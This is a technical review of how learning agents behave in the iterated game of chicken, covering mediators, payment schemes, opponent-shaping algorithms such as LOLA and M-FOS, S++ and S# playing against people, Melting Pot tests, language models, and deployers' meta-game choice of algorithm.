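The mediator learns to choose leaders so as to maximise minimum welfare. It keeps a running total of each player's payoffs so that it can pass over a player who has taken too much. After 200,000 training episodes, it achieved the optimal minimum welfare with both two and four players. A fixed rota of leaders was fairer than a permanent leader but fell short of the optimum. Results varied widely when the players voted for a leader, because selfish players often failed to agree. They also varied widely when the mediator had no running total, because leaders kept switching between fair and unfair actions.

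A running total can't deter a selfish leader in the last step, when there is no later lead to lose. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi showed this with a simpler mediator, which lets player A lead whenever A's total is no higher than B's. A learned to brake in the first three steps and go straight in the fourth and last. A braked until then because going straight earlier would have gained it 1 immediately but given B the lead. B could then have gone straight in the last step, leaving A with 2 instead of 7.

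The full mediator therefore has an extra stage after the last step, in which it can take reward from one player and give it to another. It makes no transfer if the leader has behaved well. With this threat in place, A braked in all four steps. The mediator presumably has to consider the whole episode when it decides on a transfer. If it punished selfishness only in the fourth step, the third would become the last step in which a player could safely go straight, and the same problem would return one step earlier.

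The leader's greed is still 1 in this game, but the mediator ensures that a leader gains nothing by acting on it. The follower's greed has no effect, because the rules prevent a follower from going straight against a leader who brakes. In ordinary chicken, followers would go straight, so a leader would have no reason to swerve and the mediator could do no better than rotate the lead. Each player would then average 20 in Hutter's game instead of 30, though in the other two experimental versions rotation gives the same average as mutual swerving. Even rotation requires everyone to respect the order of moves, since a player who went straight out of turn could still force the others to choose between yielding and crashing.

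### A planner that pays or fines the players

An outside agent could change the payoffs in every round instead of threatening a transfer at the end. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* introduced a planning agent that observes the players' actions and then gives each player a reward or penalty of up to 3 points. Like LOLA, it looks one learning step ahead, but it tries to raise the players' combined payoff. That total excludes the planning agent's rewards and penalties, so they affect it only by changing what the players learn.

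The chicken version has T = 3.5, R = 3, S = 2 and P = 1, so greed is 0.5 and fear is −1. Two naive learners failed to reach mutual cooperation on their own over 4,000 rounds, but they learned to cooperate when the planner intervened. The planner usually starts by rewarding cooperation, which takes few rewards while few players cooperate. Once cooperation is common, it switches to threatening to punish defectors, since it seldom has to carry out the threat. It therefore hands out less in rewards and punishments over time.

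Baumann and colleagues found that in some games, but not all, cooperation continued after they removed the planner. We don't expect it to last in chicken, because removing the planner immediately restores the original greed. Players might still change slowly if their policies have reached the flat part of a sigmoid.

In some experiments, the planner could only redistribute, taking from one player exactly what it gave to the other. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that redistribution works best in chicken and worst in the stag hunt. The payoffs suggest that it works well in chicken because a small transfer is enough. If the planner takes t from a player who goes straight and gives it to the one who swerved, greed and fear both fall by t. Chicken has only greed to remove, which takes a transfer of 0.5. In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, greed and fear are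 both 1, so the transfer has to be 1. Transfer size doesn't explain why the stag hunt came last, since a transfer of 1 would remove its fear too.

The smallest transfer that removes greed is always T − R:

| | Baumann and colleagues | Hutter | Lu and colleagues | Garcia Segura and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Payoff for going straight against a swerver, after the transfer | 3 | 30 | 0 | 2 |
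| Payoff for yielding, after the transfer | 2.5 | 10 | 0 | 2 |

In the last two games, this transfer makes the two roles equally good, so the players have nothing to compete for. But a planner that maximizes only the combined payoff would have no reason to make the transfer, because domination already gives the highest possible total in those games. It would intervene only to prevent crashes. To make the outcome fairer, the planner would need a different goal, such as minimum welfare.

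The planner must also be able to fine every player. A player it cannot fine could go straight against opponents who had learned to swerve, and the planner could only compensate those opponents.

### Payments and messages between players

Players might instead reward each other. Kölle, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication*, compared several ways of doing this in iterated chicken, using Q-learners that could see both players' previous moves. They ran each method 15 times, with 2,000 games of 50 rounds in each run.

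The most successful methods build on mutual acknowledgment token exchange (MATE), which adds two steps to each round:

1. A player whose situation has not worsened sends the other a token worth 1 point.
2. The recipient checks whether the token leaves it at least as well off as it expected to be. If so, it replies with a token worth 1 point, and if not, with one worth −1.

Players learn from their payoffs plus these tokens. In one version of MATE, a player judges its situation by comparing its latest payoff with its average in that game. In another, it also considers the future payoffs it has learned to expect.

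In the first version, suppose two players are used to swerving together and the payoffs are those of the mediator game, T = 7, R = 6 and S = 2. When both swerve, each sends a token and gets a positive reply, so each ends up with 8. If one goes straight, it gets 7 and sends a token to its victim. The victim now has 3, far below its usual 6, and replies with −1, so the defector ends up with 6. The tokens have changed greed from 1 to −2.

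But the same rule can reward domination. If one player always goes straight and the other always swerves, both keep getting what they are used to, so they exchange positive tokens and end up with 9 and 4. This may be why the first version had only moderate success, although a player that takes expected future payoffs into account could get stuck in the same way.

The experiment also included MEDIATE, in which the players work out the value of the token from experience and agree on it, and AutoMATE, in which they don't have to agree. The token's value settled at about 0.7.

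| Method | Result in chicken |
|---|---|
| MATE using expected future payoffs | High combined payoff, strong cooperation |
| MEDIATE | High combined payoff, strong cooperation |
| AutoMATE | Slightly lower combined payoff, strong cooperation |
| MATE using average payoffs | Moderate cooperation |
| Gifts from a fixed budget | Low cooperation, with some late improvement |
| Gifts at the giver's expense | Low cooperation, almost maximal inequality |
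| Messages without rewards | Low cooperation, almost maximal inequality |

Kölle and colleagues don't report how often both players swerved in chicken. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players cooperated in over 87% of rounds with the best version of MATE.

The almost maximal inequality in the last two rows suggests domination. Players soon stopped giving gifts that came out of their own rewards. This is unsurprising, since the giver loses a point immediately and benefits only if the gift changes how the recipient plays later. The recipient could see that its reward was higher, but not that it had received a gift. MATE avoids this problem because senders don't lose points by sending tokens. The tokens are extra points that the designers add to the players' rewards, so MATE is closer to changing the payoffs than to letting players trade.

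The last row, reinforced inter-agent learning, is the best test of communication alone. Players exchange two-bit messages and learn how to use them. This worked in the stag hunt, where both players prefer the same outcome, but not in chicken, where each wants the other to yield. The rewards attached to the tokens therefore seem to matter more than the exchange of information.

The "quantum" in the title refers to the simulated quantum circuits that the agents use, instead of ordinary neural networks, to estimate the value of their actions. All the agents in the chicken experiment used such circuits, including those in a baseline without any exchange, so quantum computation can't explain why MATE did better than the baseline. However, the circuits differed in size. MATE and the baseline used two qubits, the gifting methods four, and the messages six, so the weaker methods also had more to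 learn. Kölle and colleagues compared quantum agents with an ordinary network only in a separate game about harvesting apples, where the ordinary network did better than all the quantum versions. There is no sign that the quantum circuits themselves helped agents cooperate.

Tokens don't protect an agent from an opponent that doesn't count them as rewards. Such an opponent can go straight and ignore the −1 replies. It can also send the agent tokens, which make yielding seem worth 3 instead of 2, without reducing its own reward.

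### Giving each player a stake in the other's payoff

Baumann and colleagues point out that an unrestricted planner could make any of these games fully cooperative by paying each player the sum of the others' payoffs. A designer could get the same effect by changing what the agents try to maximise. Suppose each agent adds c times its opponent's payoff to its own. Greed then becomes

(T − R) − c(R − S).

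This reaches zero when c is (T − R)/(R − S), which is 1/3 in Hutter's game and 1 in the games used by Lu and colleagues and by Garcia Segura and colleagues. The same value is the discount factor above which tit-for-tat deters defection, because in both cases a player weighs a gain of T − R against a loss of R − S. Under tit-for-tat the player suffers that loss in the next round, whereas here the opponent suffers it immediately.

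In the last two games, an agent that values its opponent's payoff as much as its own is indifferent between mutual swerving and domination, because both give the same total payoff. Valuing the combined payoff removes greed in these games but gives the agents no reason to prefer the fairer outcome.

This approach is also the easiest to exploit. If c is 1/2 in Hutter's game, an agent prefers to swerve whatever its opponent does, and two such agents get 30 each. But a selfish opponent will learn to go straight and get 40, leaving the agent that swerves with an actual payoff of 0. A designer who controls only one of the two agents would therefore make that agent worse off by giving it this objective.

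### Training against a mixture of opponents

The last approach leaves both the payoffs and the objectives unchanged. Meulemans and colleagues trained naive learners together with learning-aware agents, which took into account how their behaviour would change their opponents over several episodes. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the learning-aware agents came to cooperate with each other, even if they had started out always defecting. When the group contained only learning-aware agents, they kept defecting against each other.

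Meulemans and colleagues explain this by two opposing pressures. Extortion earns more reward than constant defection against a naive learner, so playing naive opponents moves learning-aware agents away from always defecting. When learning-aware agents play each other, extortioners push one another towards cooperation. Without naive learners in the group, the agents never face an opponent that learns between episodes, so they get no evidence that rewarding cooperation would increase their own reward.

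The result also held for agents that used neural networks to process long histories and had to work out which kind of opponent they faced. These agents extorted the naive learners and cooperated with each other. According to Meulemans and colleagues, the same reasoning explains why M-FOS's self-play schedule, which begins with naive opponents, leads to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

The first of the two pressures reverses in chicken. Always going straight earns the highest payoff against a naive learner, so naive opponents would push learning-aware agents towards defection.

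Suppose an agent can't tell its opponents apart, and the other learning-aware agents always go straight. If it goes straight too, it dominates the naive learners and crashes into everyone else. If it always swerves, the naive learners will learn to go straight as well, and it gets S from everyone. Going straight is better when the share of naive learners is above

(S − P)/(T − P),

or 43% in Hutter's game, 75% in that of Garcia Segura and colleagues, and 98% in that of Lu and colleagues. Adding more naive learners to the group could therefore make cooperation less likely.

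An agent that recognises its opponent could dominate naive learners and treat other learning-aware agents differently. But the obvious way to find out whether an opponent will yield is to keep going straight, and two agents that try this on each other will crash until one gives up.

The best evidence that mixed training might still work comes from another game that Meulemans and colleagues tested, CleanUp-lite. Two players collect apples, which grow faster when the nearby river is clean. Each player wants the other to clean, but a player on its own would still find some cleaning worthwhile. This resembles chicken, where swerving is the best response to an opponent who won't. Learning-aware agents got naive learners to do much more of the cleaning. After training in a mixed group, the learning-aware agents also shared the work with each other more evenly than agents trained by the other methods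 did.

In CleanUp-lite, unlike in chicken, a player can "zap" the other, which freezes it for a while. This difference may be crucial, because players can punish a free rider without letting the river get dirty, whereas a player in chicken can punish an opponent who goes straight only by risking a crash.

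## How do learning agents fare against people and unfamiliar opponents?

An agent that has learned to dominate in chicken will do well against new opponents that learn to yield and badly against those that don't. S++, the algorithm with the best record against unfamiliar opponents, often starts aggressively but switches strategy when that fails. In a 2014 experiment with four games, including chicken, it did about as well against people as other people did. In later work, people and algorithms cooperated far more when they could exchange messages. The worked figures below are calculated from the published payoffs and rules, and the experimental results come from the papers named.

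### Bully and Godfather

Littman and Stone (2001), in *Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games*, distinguished followers from leaders. A follower, such as a Q-learner, looks for the best response to whatever its opponent is doing. A leader picks its behaviour assuming that its opponent will respond to it. Littman and Stone tested two leaders, neither of which learns.

Bully follows a Stackelberg strategy, committing to the action that gives it the highest payoff when its opponent plays a best reply. In a version of chicken with T = 3.5, R = 3, S = 1.5 and P = 1, Bully therefore always goes straight and gets 3.5 if its opponent yields.

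Godfather looks for a pair of actions that gives both players more than they can guarantee themselves. In chicken this is mutual swerving, which gives each player 3 instead of the guaranteed 1.5. Godfather offers this outcome and backs it with a threat by playing tit-for-tat, so an opponent that goes straight can get no more than 1.5 in the next round.

Littman and Stone paired both leaders with two kinds of Q-learner, one with no memory and one that remembered its own last move. The learners moved at random in a tenth of rounds. Each pair played 100 runs of 30,000 rounds, and the table shows average payoffs over the last 5,000 rounds of each run.

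| Player | Payoff against a Q-learner without memory | Payoff against a Q-learner with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Bully | 3.375 | 3.374 |
| Godfather | 2.849 | 2.948 |
| Q-learner without memory | 2.452 | 2.391 |
| Q-learner with memory | 2.535 | 2.868 |

Both learners gave way to Bully. A learner that always chose to swerve would still go straight in 5% of rounds because of its random moves, so Bully would average exactly 3.375.

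Godfather did best against the learner with memory. Godfather copies its opponent's last move, so a learner that remembers that move can predict Godfather's next one. It can learn that swerving now leads to a better payoff in the following round. The learner without memory can't make this connection, yet it also swerved most of the time. Littman and Stone's preliminary explanation is that it repeatedly forgot and relearned that going straight was a bad idea. Over a cycle of a few dozen rounds, it would swerve for a while, try going straight and do well at first, then return to swerving once Godfather had punished it.

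Two learners with memory also mostly cooperated, an exception to the usual result that one naive learner ends up dominating the other. Their average of 2.868 implies that both swerved in at least 74% of rounds, and it varied little between runs. The mild crash may have helped, because going straight against a player who also goes straight earns only 0.5 less than swerving, so a player loses little by retaliating. In *Limiting dynamics for Q-learning with memory one in two-player, two-action games*, Meylahn and Janssen (2021) later developed a method for finding every pure-strategy equilibrium between Q-learners with one round of memory, and applied it to hawk-dove.

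Bully earned more than Godfather against both learners, but it depends on its opponent being a follower. Two Bullies crash in every round and get 1 each, while two Godfathers get 3 each. Levi and colleagues see this kind of failure as a security problem, since a malicious opponent could ruin an agent's performance just by adopting the same algorithm.

### How S++ chooses between strategies

An agent that doesn't know whether it faces a leader or a follower must be able to play either role. S++, which Jacob Crandall published in 2014, does this by choosing among ready-made strategies called experts. *Cooperating with machines* (Crandall, Oudah and colleagues, 2018) describes how it works.

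S++ first uses the payoff table to calculate several compromises between the players, some fair and some favouring one of them. For each of five compromises it builds two experts. One simply plays its part in the compromise, and the other also punishes a partner who deviates. Three more experts bring the total to 13, including one that always protects itself against the worst case and one that learns a best response to its partner. S++ then repeats four steps:

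1. It estimates the highest payoff that each expert could achieve.
2. It rules out experts whose estimate is below its aspiration level, the average payoff it currently thinks it can get.
3. It picks one of the remaining experts and follows it for several rounds.
4. It moves its aspiration level towards the average payoff from those rounds.

The last step resembles the adaptive aspirations of Bush-Mosteller learners, but here an agent responds to a disappointing payoff by switching strategies for many rounds, rather than slightly changing the probability of one move.

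The payoffs in the 2014 experiment with people were T = 1, R = 0.84, S = 0.33 and P = 0. If S++ begins with an aspiration of 1 and gives the latest payoffs a weight of 10%, only experts that try to dominate can meet its aspiration at first. If the opponent goes straight too, two periods of crashing lower the aspiration to 0.81, and mutual swerving becomes acceptable. Eleven periods of crashing would lower it to 0.31, and even yielding would be acceptable.

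Crandall and colleagues observed much the same pattern in chicken, averaged over 50 trials for each opponent:

- Against another S++ agent, S++ tried to dominate and then switched to fair strategies when this failed.
- Against Bully, it learned to yield.
- Against a learner that tried to find the best response, it learned to dominate.

S++ therefore cooperates in chicken mainly when it can't exploit its opponent. By ruling out experts that fell short of its aspiration level, S++ held out long enough for the learner to give way. An older algorithm, S, which doesn't rule out experts in this way, failed to dominate the same learner consistently.

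Its punishing experts also avoid a problem with memory-one policies, which can't distinguish a player who has just defected from one who has just punished. The experts keep a running total of what the partner has gained by deviating and punish the partner until the deviation is unprofitable. With the payoffs above, a partner who goes straight against a swerver gains 0.16 and then loses at least 0.51 in a round of punishment, so one round is enough.

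Crandall and colleagues compared 25 algorithms across all 144 types of two-player, two-action game in which each player strictly ranks the four outcomes. The table shows how some of the algorithms ranked in games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. These ranks cover all the games together, not chicken alone.

| Algorithm | Rank by average payoff | Rank by worst-case score |
|---|---|---|
| S++ | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
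| Bully | 3, 2, 1 | 7, 13, 20 |
| Q-learning | 17, 17, 7 | 17, 18, 7 |
| Godfather | 11, 14, 22 | 11, 16, 23 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 9, 17, 24 | 10, 20, 24 |

Bully's average rank improved in longer games, probably because its partners had more time to learn to give way. Its worst-case rank fell because it never changes its behavior, even when it is doing badly. Godfather and win-stay, lose-shift also fell in rank in longer games, and Crandall and colleagues say this is because neither strategy adapts to its partners. Win-stay, lose-shift recovers well from mistakes when it plays itself in chicken, but it evidently isn't a good choice against a wide range of opponents.

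### Fifty rounds against people

Most learning algorithms need thousands of rounds to learn, far more than a person will play. Ishowo-Oloko, Crandall and colleagues (2014), in *Learning in Repeated Games*, therefore tested S++ and an older model-based learner, both of which learn within about 100 rounds. The older learner predicts its partner's next move from the previous round and calculates a best response.

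The 58 participants, nearly all graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, each played four games: chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and two games with three actions per player. In each game they faced another person and three algorithms (S++, the model-based learner and a version of tit-for-tat), without knowing which was which. Each pairing lasted 50 to 57 rounds, so that nobody could plan for the last round. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues analysed the first 50. Participants earned between $5 and $15, depending on their payoffs.

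Two findings are specific to chicken:

- It was the only game in which pairs of S++ agents failed to do better than pairs of people. They spent the early rounds trying to dominate each other and sometimes didn't reach mutual swerving within 50 rounds.
- Against an S++ opponent, a second S++ agent earned more than people did. This was true in each of the four games.

The payoffs show why the early aggression lost so many points. Over 50 rounds, trying to dominate earns more points than swerving together from the start only if the opponent gives way after fewer than 8 crashes. An opponent running the same algorithm is unlikely to give way that soon.

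Crandall and colleagues had people play four games against each other, S++ and a model-based learner. Averaged over the four games, S++ did about as well against people as people did against each other, and the model-based learner did worse. But people didn't set a high standard for cooperation. Pairs of people didn't cooperate consistently, and when a person played S++, both cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds.

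According to *A Model of Human Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2013), earlier experiments found that people cooperate significantly more in iterated chicken than in an iterated prisoner's dilemma with similar payoffs, so averages that combine the two games are a poor guide to either. People also carry over what they learn from one game to the other. The 2016 study *Cognitive Model of Trust Dynamics Predicts Human Behavior* tested a model of this transfer in 16 conditions. The model needed a trust mechanism to explain how people behaved, even when they played against a computerised agent. How a person plays chicken against an agent may therefore depend partly on that person's previous opponents.

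### What messages add

Crandall and colleagues next developed S#, a version of S++ that can send and understand messages. At the start of each round, the players choose from a fixed list of phrases, but they don't have to do what they say. Without messages, S# and S++ are identical.

S# generates its messages from the expert it is following. If that expert punishes deviations, S# proposes a plan and threatens to punish the partner for breaking it. If the partner complies, S# sends praise. If the partner deviates and gains from it, S# announces the punishment, carries it out and then says that it forgives the partner. The partner's messages also affect which expert S# chooses. When the partner proposes a plan that could meet S#'s aspiration, S# considers only experts whose strategies fit that plan. It gives less weight to proposals from a partner who doesn't follow through on them, and it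 may stop talking to a partner who keeps ignoring S#'s proposals.

The final experiment had 66 participants and used three games: chicken, the prisoner's dilemma and the alternator game. On average across the games, messages doubled the rate of mutual cooperation, both between two people and between a person and S#. That average doesn't establish how much messages helped in chicken, where a player might use them to propose mutual swerving, but also to announce that it will go straight whatever happens. Participants couldn't reliably tell S# from a person, although S# made more threats and people gave more praise.

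Pairs of S# agents cooperated more than pairs that included a person. Even without messages, they cooperated about as often as people who could send them. Crandall and colleagues identified two reasons for the difference. Many people broke off successful cooperation, which nearly always lowered their own payoffs, and a sizeable share didn't do what they had said they would. S# usually did neither. A later study, *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation* (2020), stresses that S# relies heavily on messages with people and often fails to establish cooperation without them.

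*Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023) provides direct evidence that messages help people in chicken. In the experiment, 150 pairs of people drove small physical robot cars towards each other over the internet for 10 rounds. Leaving the road to let the other car pass delayed a player, which cost them money. The cost was the same whether or not the other car also left the road, so R equals S and players do best by taking turns. Half the pairs could send two messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" The table shows the percentage of rounds in which players gave way as part of taking turns.

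| Driving system | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |

The automatic steering swerved at the last moment to avoid a head-on collision. It reduced crashes but also eliminated turn-taking, and people rarely used the messages. It raised P to at least S, so fear was no longer negative and drivers lost nothing by going straight at each other. This turned chicken into a prisoner's dilemma. The damage to reciprocity persisted after Shirado and colleagues switched the system off. These driving systems don't learn, but the result suggests that a machine in chicken shouldn't be judged only by how many crashes it prevents.

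### Partners that agents never met in training

Two agents that train together may learn conventions that fail with anyone else. For example, one may learn always to go straight because its partner always swerves. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) presents more than 50 simulated environments for testing how agents do with unfamiliar partners. In one of them, "Chicken in the matrix: Repeated", agents play chicken repeatedly in a simulated physical space. Before they interact, they move around gathering resources, which determine how they play. Each agent sees only the area around it and has to prepare its move over many steps instead of choosing directly between swerving and going straight.

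Researchers can train agents in the environment however they like, but not with the bots that the agents will meet in the test. For their own benchmark, Agapiou and colleagues trained agents in groups of five in the repeated chicken environment, for a billion steps each. The original version, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), specifies that agents may not learn during the test. They can still respond to what they see and remember, but their parameters stay the same.

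The main score is the average payoff of the trained agents. In chicken, an agent can raise this score by exploiting a bot that swerves, so a high score isn't evidence of cooperation. Agapiou and colleagues suggest also measuring the unfamiliar partners' payoff, because a drop in it may indicate how the agents would affect people.

The average can also hide specialisation within the group. If two of the five agents always went straight and the other three always swerved, then with Hutter's payoffs the group would average 34 against a bot that always swerves and −12 against one that always goes straight. An agent that could recognise which bot it faced would get close to 40 and 0, respectively. Testing with both kinds of bot therefore distinguishes agents that adapt from a mixture of agents that don't.

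*Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) makes the test harder by also using an unfamiliar game. It uses six Melting Pot games, including chicken, and trains agents on five before testing them on the sixth.

### Language models without further training

A language model can play chicken without any training in the game, and it can adapt during a conversation while its parameters stay fixed. If the prompt contains the earlier rounds, the model can use them to work out what kind of opponent it faces. This adaptation disappears when a new conversation starts without that history. Changes to the parameters, such as those ShapeLLM causes in its opponent, persist across conversations, so a model that has learned to yield through training will keep yielding when it meets a new opponent, at least at first.

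A model that sees only the previous round can react to that round but can't otherwise adapt, even within a conversation. Garcia Segura and colleagues' 2025 measurements of the small Gemma 2 model before training suggest how such a model would fare against Bully. When the actions were labelled with one particular pair of letters, the model swerved at least 82% of the time, whatever the outcome of the previous round. It would therefore crash into Bully in up to about 18% of rounds. With the study's payoffs of 1 for yielding and −5 for a crash, this could lower its average payoff to about −0.1, compared with 1 if it always yielded.

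With another pair of letters, the model swerved only 24% of the time in the first round and 11% after a crash. It would probably crash into Bully immediately, and each run of crashes would last about nine rounds on average. An opponent might mistake this for a determined attempt to dominate, even though different letters would have made the same model accommodating.

A model with access to the whole history might do better by recognising that Bully never swerves. But the faster it adapts, the more it behaves like one of Littman and Stone's followers, and the less time Bully spends crashing before the model starts to swerve.

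## Which update rule would the people deploying an agent choose?

Each person deploying an agent in chicken wants one that will make the other side's agent yield, but if both deploy such an agent, the two may crash. According to the published scores, the choice between naive learning and LOLA is itself a game of chicken. With other sets of algorithms, the deployers face different games, but in Hutter's experiments even the best choice earns them little more than naive learning would.

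*Is Knowledge Power?* (2024) calls this kind of choice a meta-game. Each player's only action is to pick an algorithm, and its payoff is what that algorithm earns. Hutter calls the players "principals" and defines their payoffs as what their agents earn in the final round after training. He found that counting every round instead makes no substantial difference. The equilibria below use the published average scores as the deployers' payoffs.

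### Naive learning or LOLA

Suppose each deployer can choose only naive learning or LOLA. The scores of Lu and colleagues give these payoffs:

| Own algorithm | Other deployer chooses naive learning | Other deployer chooses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | 0.00 | −0.97 |
| LOLA | 0.94 | −85.96 |

The choice of update rule is a game of chicken because 0.94 > 0 > −0.97 > −85.96, with naive learning as swerving and LOLA as going straight. Lu and colleagues don't say this, but it follows from their table. Greed is 0.94 and fear is −84.99, so a deployer gains a little by using LOLA instead of naive learning against a naive learner, but loses far more by using it against another LOLA agent.

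The deployers' game therefore has the usual three equilibria. In two, one deployer uses LOLA and the other uses naive learning. In the third, each picks naive learning with probability of about 98.9%. Committing early helps here too, because if a company could prove it had already shipped LOLA, its rival's best response would be naive learning.

The score of −85.96 comes from two agents that each act as if the other will yield, and it probably reflects an approximate version of LOLA. The game would still be chicken with far fewer crashes, because two LOLA agents average less than −0.97 if they crash in only about 1% of play. In the later tournament by Cooijmans and colleagues, the four payoffs were 0.38, −0.05, −0.40 and −1.64. Their order is the same, but the score for two LOLA agents is much less severe, so deployers in the mixed equilibrium would pick LOLA about 26% of the time instead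 of 1%. If LOLA agents never crashed, as Willi and colleagues reported for the exact version, LOLA would be the better choice against either algorithm and both deployers would use it.

### Adding more algorithms

The people deploying an agent would choose M-FOS, which learns to steer its opponent over many updates, rather than a naive learner. M-FOS scores higher than a naive learner does against all three possible opponents (a naive learner, LOLA and M-FOS), though only by 0.03 against LOLA.

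But the deployers' choice of update rule is still a game of chicken, with M-FOS now the cautious choice. Against M-FOS, LOLA scores 0.87 and a second M-FOS agent scores only −0.01, so a deployer who expects the other to use M-FOS does better with LOLA, and one who expects LOLA does better with M-FOS.

This changes if M-FOS can also learn its starting policy, because it then beats LOLA. If its other scores stayed the same, M-FOS would be the best choice whatever the other deployer did, so both would use it and average −0.01. However, Lu and colleagues report scores for this version only against LOLA, and two M-FOS agents that had learned to start by going straight might crash.

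M-FOS was also trained separately for each type of opponent. A deployer would therefore need to know the other deployer's choice before training, whereas in the calculation both deployers choose simultaneously. An M-FOS agent trained against LOLA might do badly if it then met another M-FOS agent.

Cooijmans and colleagues' own algorithm, MeVa, follows the gradient of a discounted sum of its payoffs over future updates. In their tournament, it scores higher than naive learning against every opponent for which they report both scores. The table gives the payoffs among the other algorithms they tested in every pairing, including M-MAML, the naive learner with a learned starting policy.

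| Own algorithm | Against LOLA | Against M-MAML | Against MeVa |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | −1.64 | −0.80 | 0.14 |
| M-MAML | 0.78 | −0.45 | −0.91 |
| MeVa | −0.23 | 0.17 | −0.08 |

The best replies form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. M-MAML is the best reply to LOLA, MeVa to M-MAML, and LOLA to MeVa. Whatever pair of algorithms the deployers choose, at least one deployer would want to switch. They can reach an equilibrium by randomising. For instance, each can use MeVa 87% of the time and LOLA 13%, which gives an average payoff of −0.10.

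The cycle also removes the advantage of committing first. A deployer who reveals its choice can get at most −0.23, by choosing MeVa, while the other replies with LOLA and gets 0.14. If only naive learning and LOLA were available, the deployer who committed first would dominate. Whether a deployer should announce its algorithm or keep it secret depends on which algorithms the other deployer could use.

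### How far ahead should an agent look?

Hutter let each deployer choose only its own agent's look-ahead rate, with both agents using exact LOLA and a learning rate of 1. The table shows the average payoff of a deployer's agent over 100 runs, with error bars of two standard errors. Bold marks the best responses to each opponent, including those tied within the error bars.

| Opponent's look-ahead rate | Own rate 1 | Own rate 3 | Own rate 10 | Own rate 30 |
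|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.50 ± 3.56 | **33.00 ± 2.75** | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.40 ± 0.80 |
| 3 | 9.80 ± 3.18 | **21.17 ± 3.75** | 1.00 ± 1.15 | 1.20 ± 1.36 |
| 10 | **39.99 ± 0.00** | **39.39 ± 0.84** | 19.94 ± 4.02 | 29.43 ± 3.58 |
| 30 | **39.60 ± 0.80** | **38.80 ± 1.36** | 9.83 ± 3.50 | 19.66 ± 3.94 |

A rate of 3 is the best response to every opponent, or statistically tied for best, so both deployers should choose it. Neither has a reason to go higher, because a rate of 10 or 30 earns only about 1 against a rate of 3. But when both choose 3, they average 21.17, which is statistically indistinguishable from the 20 that two naive learners average.

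With only rates 1 and 3 available, the four payoffs are 33.00, 22.50, 21.17 and 9.80, in the order of a prisoner's dilemma. The middle two are too close to establish that both deployers earn less when they both choose 3. The evidence is much clearer that a deployer needs a rate of 3 to protect itself, since against an opponent with that rate it earns 21.17 by matching it and 9.80 by staying at 1. Fear, as defined for the agents, is therefore positive here, although it is negative in the chicken game they play.

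The results are also more unequal than the average of 21.17 suggests. In most runs one deployer gets 40 and the other gets 0. Chance determines which one dominates, even though both have made the best available choice.

The two deployers earn at most 45 between them with any pair of rates in the table, compared with 60 if their agents always swerved. Hutter found more mutual swerving at some rates below 1, but he didn't include those rates in this comparison. An agent with a rate of 3 might easily exploit one with such a rate.

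### The same choice in other games

In Hutter's prisoner's dilemma, two agents with a look-ahead rate of 3 average 29.79 ± 0.40 out of a possible 30, whereas two naive learners average 10. Against an opponent with a rate of 3, the choice of rate hardly matters, since all four rates earn between 28.70 and 29.79. A deployer therefore gains nothing by trying to outguess the other deployer, and the agents cooperate anyway. In chicken, the same four rates earn between 1.00 and 21.17 against that opponent.

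The prisoner's dilemma scores of Lu and colleagues support the same conclusion. M-FOS is the best choice against naive learning, LOLA and M-FOS itself. If both deployers choose it, they average −1.01, close to the −1 of full cooperation. Self-interested deployers would therefore reach a good outcome for both, even though defection scores higher in a single round whatever the other agent does.

The opposite can happen in the tandem game, where two LOLA agents do worse than two SOS agents because the LOLA agents push the sum of their numbers too high. But when Hutter paired LOLA with SOS, LOLA exploited SOS. Choosing between the two algorithms is therefore a prisoner's dilemma for the deployers. Each does better with LOLA whatever the other uses, but both would do better if they both used SOS than if they both used LOLA.

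His update rules and settings suggest why LOLA does so well against SOS. LOLA's updates push the sum towards 1.31, while those of SOS push it back towards 1. The sum settles at about 1.19, but LOLA's number keeps rising and SOS's keeps falling to compensate. With each update, LOLA's payoff rises by about 0.03 and SOS's falls by the same amount. SOS was therefore safer than LOLA only when both deployers used SOS.

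### Choosing a language model

These comparisons involve a handful of algorithms in simulated games, and the scores leave out what each algorithm costs to run. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) studied which existing language model to deploy, a choice closer to one that companies face. They tested ten open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters in five games, including chicken. Each pair of models played 300 separate one-shot rounds, with payoffs scaled from 0 to 100.

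Granite 4.1 3B always swerved and had the highest chicken score, 87.5. The 8B model from the same family went straight in 96% of rounds and had the lowest score, 69.6. A deployer who knew only these averages would choose the 3B model.

But the averages describe a fixed pool of opponents. If every deployer chose the 3B model, a deployer who switched to the 8B model would dominate nearly every round. The models also saw only the current round, so none of them could learn to yield or to make its opponent yield.

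Mammadli and colleagues also tried selectors that pick a model each round. The most reliable was a simple bandit algorithm, which favours models that have earned more so far, but it did worse than using the best single model in every round.

### Would an agreement on algorithms hold?

The deployers cannot negotiate in any of these experiments. Under Lu and colleagues' scores, an agreement that both use naive learning would be fragile, because either deployer could gain 0.94 by secretly switching to LOLA. They could instead toss a coin to decide which of them uses LOLA. Each would expect an average of −0.015, almost as good as the 0 they would each get if both used naive learning, and neither would want to break the agreement after the toss. The loser would get −0.97 by complying and −85.96 by also using LOLA.

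Hutter's deployers have less to gain from an agreement. If both promised to use a rate of 1 instead of 3, each would gain about 1.3 on average, but either could gain another 10.5 by breaking the promise.

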